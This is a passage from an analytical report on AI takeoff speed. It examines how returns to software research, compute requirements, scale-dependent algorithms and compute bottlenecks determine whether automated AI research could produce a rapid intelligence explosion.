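Much of the chance of tripling the pace comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress becomes 8 times faster and stays at that speed, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. A tenfold pace is harder to reach, because software progress has to average 20 times its recent speed for a year. Forethought expects this only if r stays high and the limits are more than about 10 OOMs away.

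Forethought also concludes that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a year unless a major new approach to AI appears. This follows from an input to the simulation that gives software room for at most 16 years of progress, so no run can fit 30 years of progress into one year. Someone who thinks the limits on software progress are much further away has little reason to accept the conclusion.

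Allowing for retraining hardly changes the results. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Forethought describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

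Since a jump in labour can make progress fast even when r is below 1, speed alone can't reveal whether the loop is amplifying itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. His version measures how much further improvement each improvement in AI leads to:

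R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next generation of AI after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

R equals r when AI does all the research and every gain reaches the next model, because a then corresponds to λ and σ to β. If only half of the gains reach the next model, R is half of r. Burtsev's formula can therefore also describe research in which people still do some of the work. A company could have R below 1 because its reviews or training runs keep gains that its AI researchers have already found from reaching the next model.

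More money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R, just as raising the constant c speeds up software growth without changing λ or β. Heavy spending can therefore make a field advance quickly even when R is below 1. Progress can also look ordinary just after R passes 1, because the amplification is weak at first. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whether R is above 1. Researchers would have to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger one.

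Burtsev illustrates this with simulated scenarios. In his model, getting from AI with broad human-level competence to AI that is far more capable takes 72 years without any feedback from AI to AI research. With weak feedback, R stays below 1, but the interval still falls to 53 years. With stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 and drops back below it before AI reaches the human level, yet the interval is only 12 years. In the most extreme scenario, it is less than six months. These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show different kinds of behaviour and no one has measured it directly.

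His model also limits the speed of amplification. However fast the research goes, an improvement can't contribute to the next one until it has passed through a development cycle. If a cycle takes τ years, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most ln(R)/τ per year. With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months. Shortening the cycle raises this limit, but adding AI researchers doesn't, which is why the reply to the retraining objection depends so much on shorter training runs. The amplification also ends eventually. As research nears the limits of a given approach to AI, σ rises without bound and R falls below 1, until a breakthrough makes further progress possible.

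*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and makes a very rough attempt to check whether AI companies already meet it. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by more than about 15%. Even if AI had already made research four times as productive, which the paper calls very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only about 9% per point. The paper adds that the gain per point is probably rising as models improve.

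## What it would take for takeoff speed not to depend on the requirement

The condition for an accelerating loop does not include the compute requirement, but takeoff speed could still depend on that requirement. A higher requirement usually means a larger gap in effective compute when the loop starts, and the loop takes time to close it. The time needed depends on the returns to software research and on how early AI takes over that research.

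### Three possible effects

We can compare two worlds, one where full automation takes 1e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and one where it takes 1e36. AI research, chip factories and investors work the same way in both. Any consequence of the higher requirement, such as a wider effective FLOP gap or a later arrival, counts as part of its effect.

- The requirement has no effect if takeoff lasts equally long in both worlds.
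- It has a weaker effect if takeoff lasts longer in the 1e36 world, but by less than it would if AI contributed nothing to AI research.
- It has the opposite effect if takeoff is shorter in the 1e36 world.

It would take a lot for the compute requirement to have no effect on takeoff speed before full automation. The 1e36 world probably has further to go from the 20% level, and it would have to cover the extra distance in no extra time. For a higher requirement to make takeoff faster, that world would have to cover the longer distance in less time. For the requirement to have a weaker effect, AI research only has to speed up progress for part of the way.

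The natural starting assumption is that the compute requirement has no effect on takeoff speed after full automation. This holds unless a world with a high requirement and a world with a low one enter this period under different conditions, such as with different numbers of chips. In that case, a higher requirement could make takeoff either faster or slower.

### Effects, correlations and uncertainty

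A forecaster might find no correlation between the requirement and takeoff speed even though the requirement affects takeoff speed. For example, if worlds with high requirements also tended to have high returns to software research, the two effects could cancel out on average.

Slow takeoffs could also go with high compute requirements even if the requirement itself doesn't slow takeoff. Suppose AI can learn the first fifth of tasks from short examples, but has to practise tasks that last months before it can do all cognitive work. Those long tasks would raise the compute needed for full automation, and they would also slow takeoff by widening the gap between that requirement and the compute needed for the first fifth of tasks. A requirement that was high for some other reason might not slow takeoff at all.

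Davidson assumed some of these correlations in his simulations for Open Philanthropy. He linked high requirements to wide gaps, and low requirements to faster growth in AI investment, since investment would start from a lower base. He suspects that he set the correlations between his inputs too high. His test of one input at a time avoids this problem, but it held the gap fixed while the requirement changed, so it left out any effect the requirement has on takeoff speed by widening the gap.

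The requirement could also affect takeoff speed without being the largest source of uncertainty about it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures sources of uncertainty with Sobol indices, which give the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if forecasters learned an input's exact value. In his model of automated AI research, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete accounts for almost none. The model would still rule out an explosion if that growth stopped, but the growth has a low index because its plausible range is narrow and other conditions for an explosion usually fail first.

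Such rankings also depend on how a modeller divides up the inputs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will follow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of that model's parameters, which controls whether task length grows faster than exponentially, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But AI Futures Project uses task lengths to set the effective compute needed for automated coding, so this parameter seems to be part of the requirement rather than a separate input.

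### When AI research comes first

The compute requirement could have a weaker effect on takeoff speed if AI takes over AI research well before other kinds of work. The software-only feedback loop would then start while much of the gap to full automation remains, and it could supply the missing effective compute.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that AI research "may well be automated before most other work". It is mostly digital, and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate it, and they have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Davidson's model makes the same assumption. As an illustration, Davidson suggested that AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

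The following example is this report's own arithmetic, not a published forecast. Suppose AI takes over AI research at 1e30 effective FLOP in both worlds, which leaves a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the 1e34 world and 6 OOMs in the 1e36 world. Suppose also that the stock of chips is fixed, parallel work causes no losses (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software takes two months. For comparison, the first row shows effective compute growing at a steady 0.5 OOMs a year.

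| | 4 OOMs remaining | 6 OOMs remaining | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Loop with r = 1.25 | 13 months | 14.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Loop with r = 1 | 27 months | 40 months | 13 months |
| Loop with r = 0.83 | 6 years | 16.6 years | almost 11 years |

A gap of 4 OOMs is about 13 doublings, and 6 OOMs is about 20. When r is 1.25, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. After 4 OOMs of software improvement, a doubling takes about ten days, so the last 2 OOMs add only six weeks. When r is 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and after 4 OOMs a doubling takes more than a year.

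So the size of the gap nearly stops mattering if the loop accelerates, and matters more than before if the loop slows down. In the accelerating case, if AI reaches the 20% level at 1e32 in both worlds, takeoff before full automation lasts 3.7 months in the 1e34 world and 5.2 months in the 1e36 world, which is 40% longer but a difference of only about six weeks.

Chan and colleagues use more favourable numbers in their own example. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With these values and their initial doubling time of 4.5 months, both gaps would close in about a year and a half, less than two weeks apart. But a λ above 1 would mean that researchers gain from working in parallel instead of getting in each other's way.

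### Why the extra distance can cost so little

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for when the gap stops mattering. If f(A) is the speed of progress when AI is at level A, the time needed to get from A₀ to A₁ is

time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A₁

In some models, this total stays below a fixed limit no matter how high A₁ is. In the loop with r = 1.25, for example, all the doublings together take 15.5 months, so no gap could take longer than that to close.

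Progress can accelerate without meeting this condition. If f(A) is A × log(A), AI improves faster than exponentially, but the time needed to reach a given level still grows without limit as the level rises. A wider gap therefore always takes longer to close, though each extra OOM adds less time than the one before.

Ord thinks real feedback loops are unlikely to meet the condition, because each trip around the loop takes time. He calls the length of one trip the generation time and shows that the total time can stay below a fixed limit only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Larger improvements in each generation can't make up for a fixed generation time.

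Suppose that r is still 1.25 but better AI researchers replace the old ones only every three months. By the same arithmetic, the 4-OOM gap takes eight generations, or two years, and the 6-OOM gap takes ten, or two and a half years. The last 2 OOMs take six months instead of six weeks, still far less than the four years they take with steady growth.

The example is more sensitive to losses from parallel work. If λ is 0.3 and r stays at 1.25, the two gaps take about 21 and 28 months. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to make the gap unimportant. Acceleration also has to shorten the doublings substantially before AI reaches full automation.

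The slow case is too pessimistic in assuming that companies would keep the same chips for 17 years. If the stock of chips doubled every year, and the extra chips went into both larger training runs and more AI researchers, the loop with r = 0.83 would close the two gaps in about two and three years, respectively. The requirement would then have a weaker effect on takeoff speed than it does with steady growth, even though the loop can't accelerate without more chips. This calculation is generous because it sets λ to 1, which makes every extra AI researcher as useful as the last.

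### Software reaches its limits

The example also assumes that software can keep improving indefinitely. In the table below, r instead falls steadily from 1.25 to zero at the limits of software, as in Forethought's simulation. The stock of chips is again fixed, and the distance to the limits is measured from the point where AI takes over AI research.

| Distance to the limits of software | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
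|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13 months | 14.5 months |
| 16 OOMs | 16 months | 23 months |
| 11 OOMs | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 OOMs | 38 months | out of reach without more chips |

Even limits well beyond full automation can restore much of the requirement's effect on takeoff speed. With limits 11 OOMs away, the middle of Forethought's range, the last 2 OOMs take about two years because r has fallen below 1 long before the end. Forethought acknowledges that its rule for how r falls could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed high until close to the limits, the 11-OOM row would be closer to the row with no limit.

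If software progress reaches its limits before it closes the gap, more chips have to supply the rest. With a gap of 8 OOMs and only 6 OOMs of possible software progress, the physical compute in a training run has to grow a hundredfold. That takes about three years if it grows fivefold a year and almost seven if it doubles every year. Each further OOM in the requirement then adds the time it takes for chips and spending to increase physical compute tenfold, just as it would without the loop.

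### AI research is among the last tasks to go

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. They also require acting independently, handling different kinds of input and staying coherent over long projects. On this view, once AI can do a researcher's whole job, it can do most other jobs too. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, so part of AI research might be automated early and the rest late.

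Suppose AI reaches the 20% level at 1e32 effective FLOP, takes over AI research at 1e35 and reaches full automation at 1e36. At a steady 0.5 OOMs a year, the first 3 OOMs take six years. The loop with r = 1.25 then covers the last OOM in about six months. If the last two thresholds are instead 1e37 and 1e38, the steady part takes ten years and the loop still takes about six months. Takeoff before full automation is about four years longer, because the extra 2 OOMs come before the loop starts and so get no speedup from it.

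The argument for decoupling therefore holds only if the threshold for AI research lies well below the requirement for full automation and doesn't rise in step with it. The two would rise together if full automation turned out to be hard because of some general ability that AI research also needs, such as learning from a few examples. If the difficulty came instead from tasks that AI research doesn't involve, such as judging a patient's condition from sight and touch, the requirement would rise without raising the threshold for AI research.

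Epoch AI's argument doesn't quite rule out a large remaining gap, because doing most jobs isn't the same as doing all cognitive tasks, and the last few tasks could take several more orders of magnitude of compute. The argument also has little bearing on takeoff after full automation, because by then AI can do AI research by definition, and the software feedback loop can run no matter how late it started.

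### Compute cannot buy the missing abilities

The loop supplies effective compute, which helps only if more of it would produce the missing abilities. Chan and colleagues observe that AI can test a change to its own software quickly, but progress in fields such as biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. A million times more effective compute wouldn't replace clinical records that no hospital has collected. AI Futures Project has a related doubt about its own forecasts, saying it is unclear what length of task would amount to automated coding, or even whether any finite length would.

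If full automation requires experience or a discovery that is still missing, no amount of compute is enough, so takeoff speed doesn't depend on the compute requirement. But this gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff. Its speed would depend on how quickly people or AI systems could gather the experience or make the discovery.

A milder version of the problem can affect the loop directly. The usual equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, which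 happens in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, because his inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. But the result weakens the worked example, which represents all AI progress with a single number.

### The premises

For takeoff before full automation to be fast at almost any requirement, all of the following have to be true:

1. AI takes over AI research while a large part of the gap remains, and a higher requirement for full automation doesn't delay that point by much.
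2. The returns to software research are above 1 when this happens and stay there for most of the gap, and losses from parallel work are small enough for the acceleration to be strong.
3. Better software and more AI researchers can make up for a limited supply of computing power for experiments.
4. Developers can train, test and deploy new models quickly enough for each improvement to contribute to the next.
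5. The limits of software lie far beyond the level needed for full automation.
6. More effective compute, together with data that AI can generate or collect quickly, is enough to produce the abilities that AI still lacks.

The weaker claim, that the requirement only has less effect, can hold even if some of these premises fail. For instance, if r is slightly below 1, growth in the number of chips may still let the loop close a wide gap in a few years. The weaker claim depends more on the first premise. If that premise fails, most of the takeoff before full automation happens before AI has taken over AI research. The requirement then matters about as much as it would without the loop, unless partly automated research has already sped up progress.

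For takeoff after full automation, the first and last premises no longer matter much, since AI can already do all cognitive work.

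## What is known about the returns to AI research

If the stock of chips is fixed, AI systems doing research can close a wide gap quickly only if the returns to software research, r, are above 1. Nobody can yet observe r in a company where AI does all the research, so forecasters estimate it from years when people did the research. Their central estimates for AI range from about 0.3 to almost 2, mostly because they treat computing power differently.

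### How researchers estimate r

Estimating r requires a measure of software efficiency over time, usually the computing power needed to reach a fixed result, and a measure of research input, such as the number of researchers, papers or experiments, or the money spent. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is 1.5.

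This division gives only the ratio of λ (the gain from more researchers working in parallel) to β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). A λ of 1.5 with a β of 1 fits the same two growth rates as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.2. Each doubling of software takes 71% as long as the one before in the first case and 93% in the second. Steady historical growth can therefore suggest whether the loop would accelerate, but it provides almost no information about how sharply.

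### Chess engines, solvers and computer vision

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the 2024 estimates that later work builds on. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much playing strength each improvement adds. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the engine by the same amount, and treated the tests that developers ran on proposed changes as the research input. The estimated r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above this estimate, so the data don't rule out an r above 1.

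Tests use computing power, so they are an odd measure of research labour. If Stockfish had gained twice as many programmers but no more computers to test their ideas on, progress might have sped up by much less than an r of 0.83 implies.

Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem), and programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It measured research input by the number of people publishing in each field. It started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on a single data point per field. The median estimate was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant, and Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight.

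Still, returns in software look high compared with research in general. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for returns to research across the whole US economy, and got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce that figure.

### How fast software is improving

Since r is proportional to the pace of software progress, any error in the pace carries straight over into r. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the pace from several fields:

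| What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Running image-recognition models, 2012 to 2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition models, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation models | 4 to 6 months |
| Training models to play Go | 4 months |
| Training models to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10 to 18 months |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
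| Cost of running language models, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

They put most weight on language models, but they think eight months is too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. One such improvement often helps more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in one area of work. Their compromise of six months raises r by a third compared with eight.

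Eth and Davidson then compare this pace with growth in the number of human researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They treat the fixed supply of chips as a separate obstacle that would slow progress, but they think there are plausible ways around it, partly because better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past.

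Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a newer estimate of the pace of software progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate software from compute, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share their algorithms and data, so the differences between them show how much capability extra training compute adds. Ho and colleagues attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to software.

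The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, so software efficiency doubles about every four and a half months. This estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from no progress to fiftyfold a year. The first two Llama generations give four- or fivefold a year, while the third gives twentyfold. The central estimate rises to ninefold if it is based on the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capabilities.

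### Counting compute as a research input

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, re-estimated r in 2025. They first counted publications in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Chan and colleagues, who use these results as their main evidence on diminishing returns, report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both include 1.

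Ho and Whitfill don't much trust these numbers. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers (shortcuts that let information skip layers), which owe a lot to computer vision. It also misses the many people who train models at companies without publishing.

They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Over that period:

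- spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a continuous growth rate of 1.3);
- staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year (0.85);
- the efficiency of training language models, across the field, grew about threefold a year (1.1).

With staff as the only input, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. But OpenAI's researchers also had far more compute to experiment with each year. To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. A more careful count, with only research staff but with their shares in the company included, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds:

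growth of research input = ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The reduction so far is modest. The returns fall much further if the stock of chips is fixed, because labour is then the only input that can grow. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the research input by only 26%. The returns that matter for the loop are then a third of 0.96, or about 0.32.

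The estimates from publications also need to be divided by three, because people and compute produced the papers together. This lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

Faster software progress would help, but not enough. The next table repeats the calculation for several rates of progress, with OpenAI's growth in staff and compute unchanged.

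| Software progress per year | r, staff as the only input | r, staff and compute as inputs | r on a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 9-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 30-fold | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.99 |

Even at the best algorithms' pace of ninefold a year, r on fixed chips is well below 1. It reaches 1 only at around thirtyfold a year, which is within Ho and colleagues' range but far from their central estimate.

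The result depends heavily on the weight of compute. At threefold software progress, r on fixed chips exceeds 1 only if that weight is below about 16%. Spending shares are a reasonable guide to the weights if markets are competitive and companies divide their budgets so that an extra dollar is equally productive whether they spend it on compute or researchers. Companies competing for scarce chips and researchers may not be close to this balance, but a true weight of 16% would mean that OpenAI spends several times too much on compute.

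The calculation also assumes that more labour always makes up for some of the missing compute. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, the loop fails whatever r is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that the data can support opposite answers on whether labour can substitute for compute.

The estimate may also be too low. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, and staff and compute in universities have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Including university staff and compute would lower the growth of research input and so raise r. But with threefold software progress, r on fixed chips would reach 1 only if the field's combined research input had grown by as little as about 45% a year. That is hard to believe given the growth of the large AI companies, unless ideas from outside them account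 for most of the progress.

If the value of 0.32 is right and λ is 1, each doubling of software on fixed chips takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. The first few doublings could still come quickly, because research labour jumps when AI takes over the work. After that the loop would add little, and a wide gap would close at roughly the rate companies acquire chips.

### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

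Ho and Whitfill also doubt the equation behind all these estimates. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude. The equation places no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

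Since better statistics on the same historical data won't fix this, they suggest experiments:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. This would measure the weight of compute directly.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in larger ones. If small tests predict large-scale results well, researchers need less compute.
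- Vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much software progress comes from better data.

Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most progress comes from better data. They add that this wouldn't settle the question, because AI might improve data too, by filtering it or writing new training problems. The scaling tests are also hard to run, because only a company with enough compute for a leading model can check whether an algorithm works at that scale.

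### More researchers or better ones

Estimates of r usually rely on training efficiency, but the loop depends on how much research AI can do. Chan and colleagues examine this difference in a paper with 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the argument for a software intelligence explosion.

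Inference efficiency is the simpler case. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles research labour. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model with the chips it has. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. They call that assumption potentially questionable, and nobody knows whether r would be similar under the two measures of efficiency.

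The assumption might be too cautious. Tadepalli, among others, points out that many weak researchers may be unable to replace a brilliant one. Gains in capability would then be worth more than the equation implies. But measured training efficiency could also double without making AI much better at research. A proper estimate would combine both kinds of efficiency, and no one has worked out how to weigh them against each other.

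Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at the levels estimated from publications. They leave out compute bottlenecks "for simplicity", so they use the values of r from before Ho and Whitfill divided them by three. Their calculation therefore describes what would happen if experiments turned out to need little compute.

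### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

All the estimates for AI come from years when compute was growing, by about fourfold a year for notable models. Part of compute's effect on software progress came through experiments, which Ho and Whitfill try to account for. More compute can also make software look better without new research, because some algorithms have a larger advantage in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias estimates of r upwards.

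Epoch AI estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the individual changes that could add up to this gain.

Researchers took a small modern transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the method for encoding word order. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains since the older LSTM design gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they tested the changes together.

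They then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of Epoch AI's figure.

They propose scale as the explanation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one. It is about 77-fold when extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute. Even transformers without the later improvements were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3e22 FLOP.

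The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 rule, named after lead author Jared Kaplan, allocated too much compute to size. In 2022, researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The efficiency lost by following the old rule increases with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, although they don't know how many developers had followed the old rule.

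| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Changes worth about the same at every scale | 2.6 |
| All changes together | about 3,360 |
| Unexplained part of Epoch AI's estimate | 6.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI estimates. The part they could not reconstruct might come from better data, better tokenisation, many small improvements, or errors in the extrapolation. At 1e16 FLOP, progress over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

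The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extends a trend from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and because researchers have put much less work into tuning LSTMs for large runs than into tuning transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the explained gain. The total of 3,360 also has some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's statistical argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, since larger models also tended to have newer algorithms.

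A total gain of 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Epoch AI's estimate. If that slower pace had continued, Ho and Whitfill's method would give an r of about 0.65, or 0.2 on a fixed stock of chips. But the pace may not have continued. The study covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

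In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test of the same idea. They trained language models of two sizes with and without particular improvements, and measured the factor by which each improvement reduced the compute needed for training. A factor below 1 means the improvement made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
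|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation and rotary embeddings help at every scale, so progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. They classify the other two changes they tested as compute-dependent, because these harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. In published results, the largest gains also tend to be compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from the transformer at 20- to 50-fold and from mixture-of-experts at 7- to 11-fold,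 compared with about 1.7-fold for each of the two changes that helped at both sizes.

The experiment can't show much about scaling, because it compared only two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two, and its runs were far shorter than normal training. The combined gain from the changes described as independent of scale fell by almost half in the larger model, which doesn't fit that description well. The two studies also disagree about mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain. The experiment does show how a small test could lead researchers to reject an idea that would be useful in a large model.

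The sixfold pace estimated from benchmarks has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues assume that software progress is equally fast at every scale. They say compute requirements might have fallen faster at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e21, but they didn't have enough data to check.

### What scale dependence does to the compute requirement

Software can make up for a shortage of chips only if it improves while the stock of chips stays the same. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 77-fold to at least 352-fold between 2017 and 2023 because training runs got bigger, which required no new discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, a company would get the initial gain from such an algorithm but none of the later growth.

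Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can distort measured progress. Compared with LSTMs, mixture-of-experts transformers appear to improve by 63% a year as compute grows, but their efficiency advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

The compute requirement is defined with 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer, so measuring progress from 2020 excludes the 352-fold gain. From that baseline, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues could identify were worth at most about tenfold by 2023, not counting whatever part of the unexplained 6.5-fold gain belongs to those years. More than a third of that tenfold gain, as a factor, came from correcting the Kaplan rule, and developers can make that correction only once.

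If future algorithms follow this pattern, a higher compute requirement for full automation would still have most of its effect on takeoff speed. Each extra order of magnitude would still require larger training runs, and if physical compute keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

Scale dependence could also make software progress faster. GPT-6 Astra's training run was almost 80,000 times as large as the 2023 level in the study, so an algorithm that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM could bring an enormous gain at once, on chips that companies already have. These results don't rule out automated researchers finding several such algorithms in a year. But human researchers found only one change of that size in eleven years, and some candidates may look useless in any experiment much smaller than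 a full training run.

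## Whether experiments need compute that software cannot replace

A company that automates its AI research gains a huge number of researchers at once, but no extra chips for testing their ideas. Testing already uses most of the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 for r on fixed chips depends on the assumption that more labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. If it can't, the software-only feedback loop is weaker still.

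### A ceiling on what extra researchers can do

Economists usually describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the starting point. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises at that point if compute rises by 1%. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

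If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace compute entirely. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), and extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. With K held at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output approaches α^(1/ρ).

With α at 0.5, research speeds up by these factors as labour grows on a fixed stock of chips:

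| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

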